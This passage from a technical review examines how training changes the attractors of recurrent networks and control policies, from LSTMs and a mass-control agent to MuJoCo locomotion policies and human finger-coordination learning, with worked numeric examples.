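Several differences from the work on piecewise-linear networks could account for this. The bifurcation that Eisenmann and colleagues linked to diverging gradients sends a state to infinity, whereas the outputs of an LSTM's units stay between −1 and 1. An oscillation can also begin gradually, with a small amplitude, in which case the squared error need not jump.

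The losses also depend on the attractors to different degrees. In the 16-cycle task, the network had to reproduce the cycle itself. In the language task, the loss was the cross-entropy of each next word, and the network received the correct previous word at every step. Ribeiro and colleagues computed attractors under a constant input, but the input varies in real text, so the network may not get close to those attractors. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that the chaotic part of the state has little influence on the output.

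Sequence length also matters, because the theorem about diverging gradients describes the limit of a long run, whereas the language model's gradients went back at most 80 steps. Eisenmann and colleagues plotted the loss of the neuron model after every update, but in the symbol task Ribeiro and colleagues plotted performance only once every ten updates, which could hide a short spike. Gradient clipping is a less likely explanation, because Eisenmann and colleagues also used it in the ten-unit example and still found sharp jumps.

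Ribeiro and colleagues connect dynamics to loss across whole regions of parameter space, instead of at single borders. Let K be the largest factor by which one step of the network can magnify a difference in its state or parameters. If K is below 1, the slope of the loss has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the sequence length n. If K is above 1, the bound on the slope grows as K^(2n), and the bound on how quickly the slope changes grows as K^(3n). For K = 1.05 and n = 100, these factors are about 17,000 and 2.3 million.

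These are upper limits, so the loss can be much smoother than they allow, as it was in the language task. In a two-unit LSTM, however, the loss was rough where the limits suggest it would be. When Ribeiro and colleagues scaled all the weights by a common factor, the network behaved irregularly or chaotically for factors between about 0.9 and 1.45, and the loss had many local minima in the same range. Someone looking for a single cliff at a single bifurcation would miss this kind of connection between the network's behavior and its loss.

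The language models also show how much an attractor depends on where the inputs come from. During training, the network runs in open loop, receiving the correct previous word at each step. To generate text, it receives its own predicted word instead. The stable LSTM has a single fixed point under any constant input, but when it received its own predictions, it settled into repeating cycles of words, usually after more than 600 words. The orthogonal network sometimes did so after fewer than 100. The weights were the same in both modes, so following only the open-loop attractors through training would not have revealed these cycles.

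## An agent trained in a feedback loop: stability followed through training

Ger and Barak analyzed a recurrent network and its environment as one system to find attractors that exist only in closed loop. They tracked the system's stability and the loss through the same training run. The loss had already fallen a long way when the target became an attractor.

### A mass with a hidden velocity

The environment is the mass on the plain track, now moving in discrete steps:

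p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t.

At each step the network reads the position p but not the velocity v, so it has to infer v from how the position changes. It has 100 units with activities h, and its output is the force u:

h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + m p_{t+1}), u_{t+1} = z·h_{t+1}.

Here m, W and z are the input, recurrent and output weights. Each episode lasts 50 steps and starts from a random position and velocity, both between −2 and 2. The loss is the average of p² + v² over the episode, with no penalty on force in the main experiment.

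Ger and Barak trained one copy of the network in closed loop, by gradient descent on this loss. They trained a second copy in open loop from the same starting weights, using a network that had already learned the task as its teacher. During training, they also connected the second copy to the mass to measure its closed-loop test loss.

### The joint matrix

To analyze the closed loop, Ger and Barak dropped the tanh, which makes the network linear. The position, the velocity and the 100 activities then form one joint state s, with

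s_{t+1} = P s_t, P = [A, Bzᵀ; mCA, W],

where the semicolon separates the upper blocks of P from the lower ones. A describes how the mass moves by itself, and B adds the force to its velocity. C picks out the position, which reaches the network through m.

Each eigenvalue of P is the factor by which one pattern of deviation from the target changes per step. A complex pair describes an oscillation whose size is multiplied by the pair's modulus (absolute value) at each step. The mass at rest at zero is an attractor if every eigenvalue of P lies inside the unit disk, meaning its modulus is below 1.

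The eigenvalues of W alone can't settle this. For example, take a network with W = 0 that applies the force u_t = −0.3p_t. The largest eigenvalues of P have a modulus of 1.14, so the mass swings wider and wider. Now add recurrent weights that let the network remember one earlier position, so that

u_t = −0.3p_t + 0.25p_{t−1}.

The difference between the two positions gives the network an estimate of velocity, so the largest modulus drops to 0.86 and the mass comes to rest at zero. Yet all the eigenvalues of W can be zero in both networks.

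The trained W was close to rank 1, so W ≈ abᵀ for two vectors a and b. The eigenvalues of P that matter then depend on only four numbers, the overlaps z·m, z·a, b·m and b·a.

Ger and Barak fitted u ≈ −k₁p − k₂v to recorded trajectories from the full tanh network. In this discrete-time version of the task, a controller of this form is stable if 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2. Oscillations stop shrinking and start to grow as k₁ rises past k₂.

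### The loss falls before the target is an attractor

Early in training, W hardly changes, and the network learns to push against the current position. Write σ for the overlap z·m. The force is then σp, and the two eigenvalues that matter are

λ = 1 ± √σ.

No value of σ makes the target an attractor. If σ is positive, one eigenvalue exceeds 1 and the mass moves away from the target. If σ is negative, the eigenvalues form a complex pair with modulus √(1 + |σ|), and the mass oscillates with growing amplitude. At σ = 0 there is no force, and the mass keeps its initial velocity.

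When σ = −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with a modulus of about 1.02, so deviations grow about 2.7-fold in 50 steps and about 6,800-fold in 450. When σ = +0.04, they grow about 9,100-fold in 50 steps. This asymmetry steers training toward small negative values of σ. When Ger and Barak started many networks with different overlaps, all ended this stage with a small negative σ.

Such a controller can lower the loss in short episodes but raise it in long ones. In 50-step episodes, a mass with no force on it has a loss of about 1,150, averaged over the starting states in the experiment. Setting σ to −0.04 lowers this to about 52. In 450-step episodes, the same change raises the loss from about 90,000 to about 44 million.

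A 50-step episode therefore shows little sign that the target is not an attractor, and even less closer to the border. With a modulus of 1.001, deviations grow by only 5% in 50 steps and take almost 700 steps to double. Someone who suspects this problem can check for it by running the agent for much longer than its training episodes or by computing the eigenvalues of the joint system.

### The plateau and the conflict behind it

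After the first drop, the loss reaches a plateau. The network can't stabilize the mass until it changes its recurrent weights to estimate velocity. The plateau ends in a behavioral bifurcation, as the dominant pair of eigenvalues enters the unit disk. The mass then reaches the target after oscillating for a long time. The fitted gains of the tanh network cross into the stable region at the same point in training.

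The crossing itself doesn't force the loss to drop. As the modulus falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the size of a deviation after 50 steps falls smoothly from 1.64 to 0.61 times its initial value. Ger and Barak attribute the drop in loss to the network gaining a velocity estimate, after which its output weights can grow without destabilizing the mass. On this account, the bifurcation and the end of the plateau coincide because both depend on the same change inside the network.

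They attribute the plateau to a conflict between short-term and long-term control, whereas in many other networks the cause is passage near a saddle. Suppose that only the error at the third step counted. For a network that responds only to the current position, the best σ would be about −0.47, and deviations would grow about 14,000-fold in 50 steps. If only the distant future counted, σ should be as close to zero as possible. Ger and Barak combine the two aims in an approximate loss,

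L_eff = α L_∞ᵀ + (1 − α) L₀,

where L₀ measures the error at the third step, L_∞ approximates the squared modulus of the dominant pair, and T is the episode length. Descending on L₀ alone made the imaginary part of the eigenvalues larger, which means faster and less stable oscillations. Descending on L_∞ alone moved them straight down. Only a mixture reproduced the zigzag path into the unit disk that they saw in simulations.

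They then trained networks from the same starting point with different episode lengths. The dominant eigenvalue rose with short episodes and fell with long ones, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that episode length changes the direction of learning, but it doesn't establish a critical length below which training never stabilizes the mass.

The zigzag also depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the output weights alternated between stronger values, which help early in the episode, and weaker ones, which help later. Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients, removed the zigzag and usually shortened the plateau.

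*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) found a similar effect with a different kind of horizon. Many reinforcement-learning agents add up actual rewards for some number of steps, the horizon, and then estimate the rest. With a shorter horizon, agents moved away from the best memoryless policy, and with a longer one they reached it. Giving the agents the last 32 observations made no difference in the main experiments, although those observations contained the information needed to estimate the hidden state. An earlier implementation did benefit from them in a shorter training run.

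Once the joint system is stable, the loss drops again, and the network learns to bring the mass to zero quickly and without oscillation. A third eigenvalue, which is real, grows during this stage and begins to affect the motion. The conflict between the early and late parts of an episode continues, since updates that improve one typically make the other worse.

The three stages also appeared in a continuous-time network and in networks with a penalty on force, so they don't depend on one exact version of the task. But the order of learning is weak evidence for a conflict over stability. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyzes agents that learn to intercept a target in open loop. Those agents also tend to learn to reach the target before they learn to move efficiently, because of a gap between fast and slow modes of learning.

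### Why imitation passes through a peak

The network trained by imitation at first improved much like the other network. Its closed-loop test loss then rose to a sharp peak and fell again. The imitation loss improved only slightly during that fall. Over the whole run, the imitation loss fell about tenfold and the test loss about 10,000-fold.

The controller with one remembered position shows how this can happen. Let the teacher be u_t = −0.3p_t + 0.25p_{t−1}, and give teacher and student random inputs with a variance of 1. A student that always outputs zero has an imitation loss of 0.1525. If it first learns the response to the current position, the imitation loss falls to 0.0625, but the joint system now has a modulus of 1.14, and the test loss rises from about 1,150 to about 155,000.

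The mass becomes stable when the second coefficient the student is learning passes 0.163. The imitation loss is then about 0.0075, and its curve shows no distinctive change at that point. A recurrent network may well learn the coefficients in this order, because the second is the product of two overlaps, z·a and b·m, which both start near zero.

Ger and Barak suggest a similar cause. Imitation doesn't penalize long-term instability, so the output weights can grow before the recurrent weights are ready. Policies trained by imitation on harder control tasks can also swing between high and low reward while their imitation loss barely changes.

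Engineers can prevent this by keeping a second controller in the loop. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) assumes a conventional controller that keeps the joint system stable whatever the network's parameters are. An error in those parameters then shifts the state by a bounded amount, although the shift can be large if the conventional controller leaves the system close to instability.

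### Tracking a moving target, and a comparison with people

Ger and Barak also trained networks to make a cursor follow a target in two dimensions. The target's motion combined four frequencies, 0.1 and 0.3 cycles per second horizontally and 0.2 and 0.4 vertically. Each episode lasted 30 seconds, or 300 steps.

In closed-loop training, the loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned to follow the next higher frequency. While learning the second frequency, it temporarily got worse at the first. Networks trained by imitation again had a peak in test loss, then improved more evenly on all four frequencies. They learned the task only if the teacher controlled the cursor during training, because random inputs led to unstable or ineffective controllers.

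The human data came from an experiment by Avraham and Mawase in which people did a similar task with the cursor's motion mirror-reversed. For each frequency, Ger and Barak found the first of 20 practice blocks in which the participants' average response in the correct direction exceeded a threshold of 0.3. Like the networks, people took longer to learn the higher frequencies, and the two curves had similar shapes.

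Each curve in this comparison has four points. Ger and Barak divided each learning time by the total length of training, so the curves only show relative timing. Averaging over participants can hide sudden improvements by individuals, so the human curve isn't evidence of stages, let alone of a bifurcation.

The starting points may also differ. The network began with random weights and had to build a controller from scratch. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, discuss whether people facing a mirror reversal also build a new controller or keep their existing one and aim it at a different point.

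### What a linear system leaves out

The theory describes a linear network with exact gradients, whereas reinforcement learning usually has to estimate them from noisy rewards. The simulations of the mass used a tanh network, but the mass's dynamics were still linear.

A more basic limit is that the experiment doesn't show an agent switching from one goal to another. A linear system has one isolated resting point, unless an eigenvalue is exactly 1. Training can make that point stable or unstable, but it can't replace it with a different target. The bifurcation at the end of the plateau is therefore when the agent acquires a behavioral target.

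Even for linear networks, the predicted eigenvalue paths during the plateau are best read as a qualitative guide. Ger and Barak derived them by applying gradient descent directly to the overlaps, while real training changes the weights. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) shows that these procedures can produce qualitatively different learning curves. The speed at which an overlap changes depends on other properties of the weights, such as their overall size, and some of these properties don't affect the network's output. In one example, two networks behaved identically before training, but only one went through a plateau. The simulations of complete networks are therefore stronger evidence than the predicted paths.

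The same paper extends the theory to nonlinear networks. One of its tasks requires a network to stay in one of two states until a pulse switches it, which no linear network can do. For large rank-1 networks, ten quantities were enough to predict the loss curve closely, though the prediction became less accurate with larger learning rates or with Adam. The tasks had no environment for the network to act on. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also treats nonlinear networks, and describes how slow learning can turn the network's own dynamics from chaotic to stable.

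*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), one of two other studies that include an environment, examines trained agents that keep their memory from one episode to the next. Agent and environment settled together into a repeating cycle and returned to it after a disturbance to either the physical state or the memory. These tests show that a nonlinear agent and its environment can have a joint attractor, but the agents had already finished training.

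In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) tracked nonlinear agents as they learned to balance a pendulum upright. During training, a stable fixed point appeared in the network and moved toward the state that represents the upright position. Across five training runs, the agent earned more reward the closer this point came to its final location. A second, unstable fixed point, corresponding to the pendulum hanging down, appeared later.

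The network's stable point corresponds to the upright position, where the uncontrolled pendulum is unstable, and its unstable point to the hanging position, where the pendulum is stable. When the upright position became an attractor of the joint system therefore cannot be determined from these fixed points alone. One could instead linearize the network and pendulum together around the upright position at each saved training step and track the eigenvalues. One would also have to search for other resting points and cycles, because a nonlinear agent that loses one target may settle on another.

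## Control policies: how small weight changes alter behavior

For a simulated walking robot, the behavioral target is usually a gait, which is a cycle rather than a resting point. Finding a gait and computing its stability at every training step takes a lot of work, so researchers usually measure the return (the total reward in an episode) instead. They record how it changes when they alter the weights slightly, or from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next.

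### Steady loss, unsteady reward

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), Block, Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controller, also a neural network, on five locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots were a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The expert controlled each robot for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The imitators learned in open loop, without controlling the robots themselves, to reproduce the expert's actions in 900 of those episodes. Block and colleagues then had each imitator control its robot from 20 fixed starting states.

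The main experiments focused on the walker, where the average reward could change by more than half of its maximum between individual updates, while the imitation loss varied by less than 1% of its range. Further tests covered 40,401 policies around each of two checkpoints, produced by moving the weights in small steps along two gradient directions. Good and bad policies lay very close together, although the loss was almost linear over the same region.

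Block and colleagues attribute the swings to gradient variance amplification. Each update estimates the gradient from only 32 examples, so the weights keep jittering, and the feedback loop between robot and policy amplifies the jitter. Their experiments support this explanation. Larger batches and a rapidly decreasing learning rate, which both reduce the jitter, helped. Larger networks, standard regularization, and giving the imitator fresh expert data at every step did not remove the swings.

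The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

θ̄ ← (1 − β)θ̄ + βθ,

and let the averaged copy control the robot. Training itself continues from θ, so the average has no effect on it. Block and colleagues measured how far the reward ranged during the middle half of training, as a fraction of the expert's reward. For their standard network, averaging cut this range from 0.19 to 0.03, and for a transformer of the same width it went from 0.56 to 0.10. The swings were much milder for the ant and the humanoid to begin with.

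### Growing errors without a bifurcation

A swing in reward does not have to involve a bifurcation. Suppose a robot's lean x follows

x_{t+1} = 1.01x_t + d,

where d is a small constant error in the learned policy. The robot starts upright at x = 0 and falls if the lean exceeds 1 in either direction. With d = 10⁻⁷, the lean reaches only 0.21 after 1,000 steps and the robot completes the episode. With d = 10⁻⁶ it falls at step 926, and with d = 10⁻⁴ at step 464. The squared imitation error is at most 10⁻⁸ in all three cases. The equilibrium is unstable whatever d is, so the robot has no upright attractor to lose.

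A stable loop also amplifies errors, but only up to a limit. If we replace 1.01 with 0.99, the lean settles at 100d. The robot stays up when d = 0.0099 but falls at step 460 when d = 0.0101, because the lean's resting point has moved slightly, from 0.99 to 1.01, past the point at which the robot falls.

Block and colleagues construct an environment where they prove that the worst small error in a policy reduces reward by an amount that grows exponentially with episode length, while the imitation loss stays proportional to the square of the error. However, when they trained imitators on linear systems at the edge of stability, the reward swung only after they added a cliff, a point beyond which the reward drops sharply. Ordinary training noise may rarely produce the worst possible error, so the cliff could matter more than the exponential growth.

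They also analyze a cliff on its own. The loss is ½(θ − μ)², and the reward collapses if θ is more than 0.2 from μ. With a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1, training leaves θ scattered around μ with a standard deviation of 0.23, so it is over the cliff about 38% of the time. A running average of θ with β = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.07 and is over the cliff about 0.3% of the time. Averaging works whether the cliff is a fall, a basin boundary or a bifurcation. Its success therefore supports the claim that noisy updates cause the swings, but doesn't show which kind of cliff the updates are crossing.

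The same amplification can occur when a language model takes its own output as input. Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on children's stories, and nearby checkpoints continued the same story with different events. They say such checkpoints can "bifurcate", but diverging texts are not evidence of a bifurcation in the sense used here.

### What a single update can do

Swings also occur when agents learn in closed loop. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied 600 policies from three reinforcement-learning algorithms, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs per algorithm. They made 1,000 updated copies of each policy, each with one update based on different data, and ran every copy for 1,000 steps. The environment and the policies were deterministic and the starting state was always the same, so any difference in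 return came from the update.

Rahn and colleagues studied the return landscape, which is the mapping from a policy's parameters to its return. They found that policies with the same average return after an update could differ greatly in how much that return varied. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value. In the hopper task, one policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to failure, while another with a similar return had an upright, very stable gait.

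To see how the failures happened, they compared successful and failing policies that were one update away from the same starting policy. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing policy made a sudden misstep. This ended the episode for the walker, while the half-cheetah got stuck in a low-reward state, from which it sometimes recovered.

You can't tell from a record of rewards whether the robot has left the basin of a gait that still exists or the gait itself has ceased to exist. A robot can follow a gait for a while after the gait is gone, just as the mass on its track lingers near its old target just past a fold.

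How much the weights can change before a policy loses its task also depends on the training algorithm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a random change has to be before half of 64 altered copies lose the task. The change had to be 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies, which learn by testing randomly altered copies of a policy, as for PPO, a standard gradient-based algorithm. The ratio depends on the definition of losing the task.

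### Straight lines between policies

Rahn and colleagues also looked at larger distances by taking pairs of policies with similar returns and testing policies along the straight line between their weights. When the two came from different training runs, the return often dropped far below its value at both ends of the line. This drop was typically absent between policies from the same run. They used this finding to develop a procedure that moves a policy to a less sensitive region of weight space while keeping its return about the same.

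A valley between two runs does not mean that the runs learned different behavior. Take the discrete-time version of the mass and a controller with two hidden units:

u = −0.2 tanh(2p) − 0.8 tanh(v).

Near zero, the controller is approximately linear, with gains k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.8. It is stable because k₁ is smaller than k₂ and k₂ is below 2 + k₁/2. Swapping the two units gives an identical controller at a different point in parameter space. Halfway between the two points, both units compute tanh(p + 0.5v) and have an output weight of −0.5. The gains there are k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5, so small oscillations grow by about 22% per step.

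The line between these identical controllers crosses the bifurcation set twice, about 13% of the way from each end. The behavior does bifurcate at these crossings, but gradient flow need not follow this line. The smoother lines between checkpoints from the same run are more relevant to training, although a straight line between distant checkpoints can still miss a border that the run crossed and recrossed.

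### How separation makes the return rough

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. If two trajectories start a tiny distance δ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly δe^(λt), so they converge when λ is negative. At a resting point, the largest exponent is the logarithm of the largest modulus among the eigenvalues, so it passes through zero when the point loses stability.

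Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, relate this exponent to the discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ. If

λ > −log γ,

trajectories separate faster than the discount shrinks the later costs. The total discounted cost J may then have no finite slope. Wang and colleagues prove, under suitable continuity assumptions, that for small changes in the parameters

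|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −log γ/λ.

The difference between a smooth function's values at two points shrinks at least in proportion to the distance between the points, which corresponds to α = 1. When α is below 1, the difference can shrink much more slowly.

The exponent α depends on how fast trajectories separate relative to how fast the discount shrinks. Two trajectories that start δ apart take about log(1/δ)/λ steps to reach a distance of order one. After that, their costs can differ by a fixed amount per step, but the discount has already fallen to γ^(log(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α.

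A variant of one of their examples shows how weak this dependence on distance can be. Let

x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + d,

but hold x between −1 and 1, and let each step cost |x|. With γ = 0.99, λ is 0.095 and −log γ is 0.010, so α is about 0.105. Starting from x = 0, the total discounted cost is 33 when d = 10⁻⁶, 7.7 when d = 10⁻¹², and zero when d is exactly zero. Making the error a million times smaller reduces the cost by a factor of only 4.3.

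The cost is so sensitive because the starting point lies exactly on the boundary between the basins of the system's two attractors, at 1 and −1. Both attractors exist on either side of d = 0, and no bifurcation occurs there. The system is also not chaotic.

In chaotic systems, the cost can be rough over a whole range of parameters. Wang and colleagues show this with the logistic map, s_{t+1} = θs_t(1 − s_t), whose discounted cost fluctuates sharply even over tiny intervals of θ. Every interval of θ in the map's chaotic range contains bifurcations, so the roughness is hard to separate from the bifurcations.

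The theorem only limits how rough J can be. If every state costs the same, for example, J is constant however chaotic the behavior is. Wang and colleagues therefore also estimated α by changing the weights at random and measuring how the variance of J grew with the size of the changes. With γ = 0.9, the estimate was about 0.99 for an inverted pendulum, which indicates a smooth cost, and about 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion. They used randomly chosen weights, so these figures do not measure how rough the cost is around a trained policy. They also approximated J by its first 1,000 steps. The cost over a finite number of steps is smooth if the dynamics are smooth, so the curve they computed may be extremely steep rather than fractal.

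### When the best controller is unstable

The same condition implies that a smooth return is no guarantee of stability. If λ lies between zero and −log γ, the behavior is unstable, but the discount shrinks later costs fast enough to keep J smooth. The policy with the highest return can even be in this unstable region. Suppose

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u, u = −kx_t,

with a cost of x² + 10u² per step and γ = 0.5. The controller stabilizes x = 0 if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

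J = (1 + 10k²) / (1 − 0.5(1.2 − k)²).

The cost is lowest at k ≈ 0.144, where x grows by 5.6% per step, or about 230-fold in 100 steps. Gradient flow that starts from the stable controller k = 0.3 crosses the behavioral bifurcation at k = 0.2 and continues to 0.144 because the cost falls smoothly along the way, from 3.19 to 2.73.

Without discounting, the rising cost would keep training away from the border. Lowering the penalty on force from 10 to 1 would also do so, because the best gain would then be about 0.54, well inside the stable region. A discount factor of 0.5 is unusually low. With γ = 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to make the best controller unstable, and with γ above about 0.83, no penalty, however large, would make it unstable in this system.

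### The attractors of finished policies

Returns averaged over many starting states can hide an attractor that few of those states reach. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for such attractors in two tasks. The controller had to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright in one task, and do the same with a pole on a moving cart in the other. The controllers were deep networks, small networks with 10 or 25 hidden units, and short formulas.

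Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary search to look for starting states from which the system earned very low returns and never settled near the upright position. When the resulting motion seemed to repeat, they refined it into a candidate cycle and tried to prove that an exact cycle existed nearby.

An ordinary computer simulation cannot prove that the cycle exists, because it makes rounding errors. Cyranka and colleagues therefore replaced every number with an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. They wrote the cycle as the solution of a set of equations and showed that a correction step brings any two nearby guesses closer together. The step therefore has exactly one fixed point in that neighborhood, which is the cycle. This proves that the cycle exists, but the evidence that it attracts nearby states comes from simulations, which settle onto it.

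One of the pendulum formulas had a cycle of this kind in the simulator used for training, even though its average return was not far from the deep network's. Other cycles appeared when the researchers changed the simulator's time step or its method of calculation. A formula published by an earlier group averaged a return of −150 in the original simulator and −703 in one that used a different method. The deep network averaged −149 in the first and −138 in the second.

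The simulation method can determine whether a resting point is stable. For example, a simulator might run the plain-track mass with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.04 in time steps of 0.05. If it updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, oscillations shrink by about 0.1% per step. If it updates both from their old values, oscillations grow by about 0.025% per step with the same controller. The control parameter in experiments like these is a property of the environment, so the experiments do not show what happens when training changes the weights.

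The deep networks were more robust than the formulas, but one still had cycles. Cyranka and colleagues found no stable cycle for the deep pendulum controller. For the deep cart-and-pole controller, they proved that cycles exist at time steps equal to or close to the one used in training. These cycles are small oscillations around the upright position, so the attractor is close to the intended target but is not a state of rest.

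*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reported that recurrent policies also settle into cycles in agents that keep their memory between episodes. It estimated Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps for the joint system of agent and environment. The exponents were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights. This held for three combinations of network, task and training method, including one trained with evolution strategies. If training starts from such random weights, the exponent must therefore change sign at some point, but the study did not measure when.

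A single agent had many cycles, each with a different behavior. Setting part of the agent's memory to values from the right cycle let it follow the best route through a maze almost immediately. It then settled in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 when it had to explore first. An agent can therefore switch cycles without any change in its weights, so comparisons between checkpoints have to control for what is in memory.

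### Tracing a drop in return to an attractor

Some of these experiments show that small weight changes can greatly alter the return, and others show that trained policies can have attractors, some of them undesirable. None of them shows that losing an attractor caused a particular drop in return. Block and colleagues and Rahn and colleagues compared nearby policies but did not track their attractors, while the studies that identified attractors examined policies after training.

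One could test whether a large drop in return between two adjacent checkpoints comes from a behavioral bifurcation by changing the weights in small increments from the better checkpoint to the worse one. The robot would first settle into its gait at the better checkpoint, then continue from its current state after each increment. At each increment, one would measure the factor by which a small deviation from the gait changes over one stride. If the modulus of this factor reaches 1 and the gait then disappears or becomes unstable, the agent has crossed a behavioral bifurcation.

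If the gait remains stable all the way to the worse checkpoint but the robot fails from its usual starting state, that state has left the gait's basin of attraction. If deviations were already growing at the better checkpoint, the gait was never an attractor, and error amplification is the more likely explanation. The gait may also stay stable but move past the limit where the simulator ends the episode, as with the robot whose resting lean moved from 0.99 to 1.01.

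## Human movement: two ways practice changes the stable patterns

Experiments on people learning a new finger movement measured each learner's stable patterns, or attractors, before, during and after practice, which the studies of walking robots did not do. The researchers had no access to a person's parameters, so practice time has to be used in their place. The experiments can therefore show how the attractors of behavior change, but not whether the learning process itself has a bifurcation.

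### Relative phase and the scanning probe

The learner moves both index fingers back and forth at the same rate. The relative phase φ measures how far one finger lags behind the other, with a full cycle counted as 360°. At 0° both fingers flex together, and at 180° one flexes while the other extends. Most people can hold only these two patterns without practice, and they switch from 180° to 0° when the movement gets fast enough. The standard description is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation,

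φ' = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive. Here 0° is always an attractor, and 180° is one only if a is less than 4b. With a = b = 1, an unstable equilibrium at about 104° separates their basins, so a learner who starts at 90° drifts toward 0°.

*Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* (Zanone and Kelso, 1992) used a procedure, later called a scanning probe, to find a person's attractors. The learner flexes each finger in time with one of two blinking lights. The phase difference between the lights rises from 0° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 20 seconds at each step and no feedback on performance. The behavior is closed-loop because the learner's sense of where the fingers are influences the next movement, although the lights do not respond to the fingers.

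A learner asked to produce a phase near an attractor produces one closer to the attractor. *Learning and Recall in a Dynamic Theory of Coordination Patterns* (Schöner, 1989) represents the lights by adding −c sin(φ − ψ) to the equation, where ψ is the phase they specify and c is the strength of their pull. With a = b = 1 and c = 5, learners asked for 135°, 150° and 165° produce about 149°, 161° and 171°. The error shrinks as the requested phase approaches the attractor at 180°, where it is zero. In a probe, an attractor therefore appears as a phase where variability is low and the error passes through zero from positive to negative as the requested phase increases.

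### Five learners over five days

Zanone and Kelso had five people practice 90° for five days, normally with 15 trials a day and feedback after each trial. They ran four probes a day and another a week later.

On average, the produced phase approached 90° and its standard deviation within a trial fell by about half, mostly in the first two days. The average probe had attractors at 0° and 180° before practice and a third near 90° afterwards, which was still there a week later. The learners could also hold 90° from memory for a minute, with only a single light to give the tempo, about as well as on the last day of practice.

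However, this average describes only one of the five learners well, T.M., who clearly began with two attractors and gained a third. T.M.'s probe responses first clustered firmly around 90° at the same point that T.M. first produced 90° in a practice trial. The other four learners already had a middle pattern. M.S., for example, had one at about 115°, which moved quickly toward 90°.

J.T. also had a middle pattern, but early in practice kept switching between two fairly stable patterns, at about 90° and 180°, staying at each for four or five seconds. A trial divided equally between the two would have a mean of 135° and a standard deviation of 45°. Someone who saw only those numbers might conclude that J.T. was performing 135° badly.

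In theory, the weaker of the original patterns, 180°, should lose stability as the new one forms. In the final probes, performance was erratic when the lights set a target above about 120°, and the 180° pattern almost disappeared from one of T.M.'s probes. But when Zanone and Kelso compared the first and last probes statistically, they found significant changes in variability near 0° and 90° but not near 180°. The evidence that the 180° pattern lost stability is therefore stronger in individual records than in the group data.

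### A pattern that nobody practiced

The follow-up study, *Coordination Dynamics of Learning and Transfer* (Zanone and Kelso, 1997), tested 14 people over two days and probed the whole circle from 0° to 360°. Ten began with attractors only at 0° and 180°. Five of them practiced 90°, and the other five practiced 270°, which is the same pattern with the other finger leading.

Over 50 trials, these ten learners' average error fell from 55° to 8° and their standard deviation from 30° to 13°. The final probe showed new attractors at both 90° and 270°, whichever pattern they had practiced. In 11 of the 500 practice trials, learners switched spontaneously between the practiced pattern and its mirror image. These switches all occurred after a learner's tenth trial and before the twenty-fifth.

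The Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation is symmetric in φ and −φ, and practice seems to preserve this symmetry. The change in the mirror pattern, −φ, is stronger evidence for a change in the attractors than improvement on the practiced pattern, because the learners had no feedback on the mirror pattern and no reason to work on it. Testing only the practiced pattern would have missed this change.

The other four people started with attractors besides 0° and 180°, and practice moved these instead of adding new ones. Zanone and Kelso observed some of them partway through the shift. One attractor that began near 90° had reached about 120° by the second day, on its way to the practiced phase of 135°. Another moved from 60° to 105° and then to 135°. The mirror-image attractors also moved.

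### Similar accuracy by two routes

In *Beyond the blank slate*, Kostrubiec, Zanone and colleagues (2012) call these two ways the bifurcation route and the shift route. Drawing mainly on data from a 2006 experiment, they counted a pattern as stable if its average error and standard deviation were both below 20°. Learners with stable patterns at 0° and 180° practiced 90°, and those who also had one at 90° practiced 135°, so the target lay between two existing stable patterns in both groups.

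The average error approached zero in both groups, but variability fell only in the group that practiced 90°. Probes before and after practice showed that this group gained a new attractor at 90°. In the other group, the attractor at 90° moved toward 135°, and the number of attractors stayed the same.

We cannot tell from a falling error curve whether practice created an attractor or moved one, because the learner ends up near the requested phase in both cases. We can find out which patterns exist only by taking measurements at other phases.

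Variability is less useful for telling the two routes apart than this comparison suggests. The shift group's variability was already low at the start, so it had little room to fall. Zanone and Kelso also wrote in 1997 that variability did decrease in their four shift learners, though they did not show the data. A sudden drop in error together with a temporary rise in variability is more informative. Kostrubiec and colleagues show this in one learner who took the bifurcation route, but it is visible only in individual trial records.

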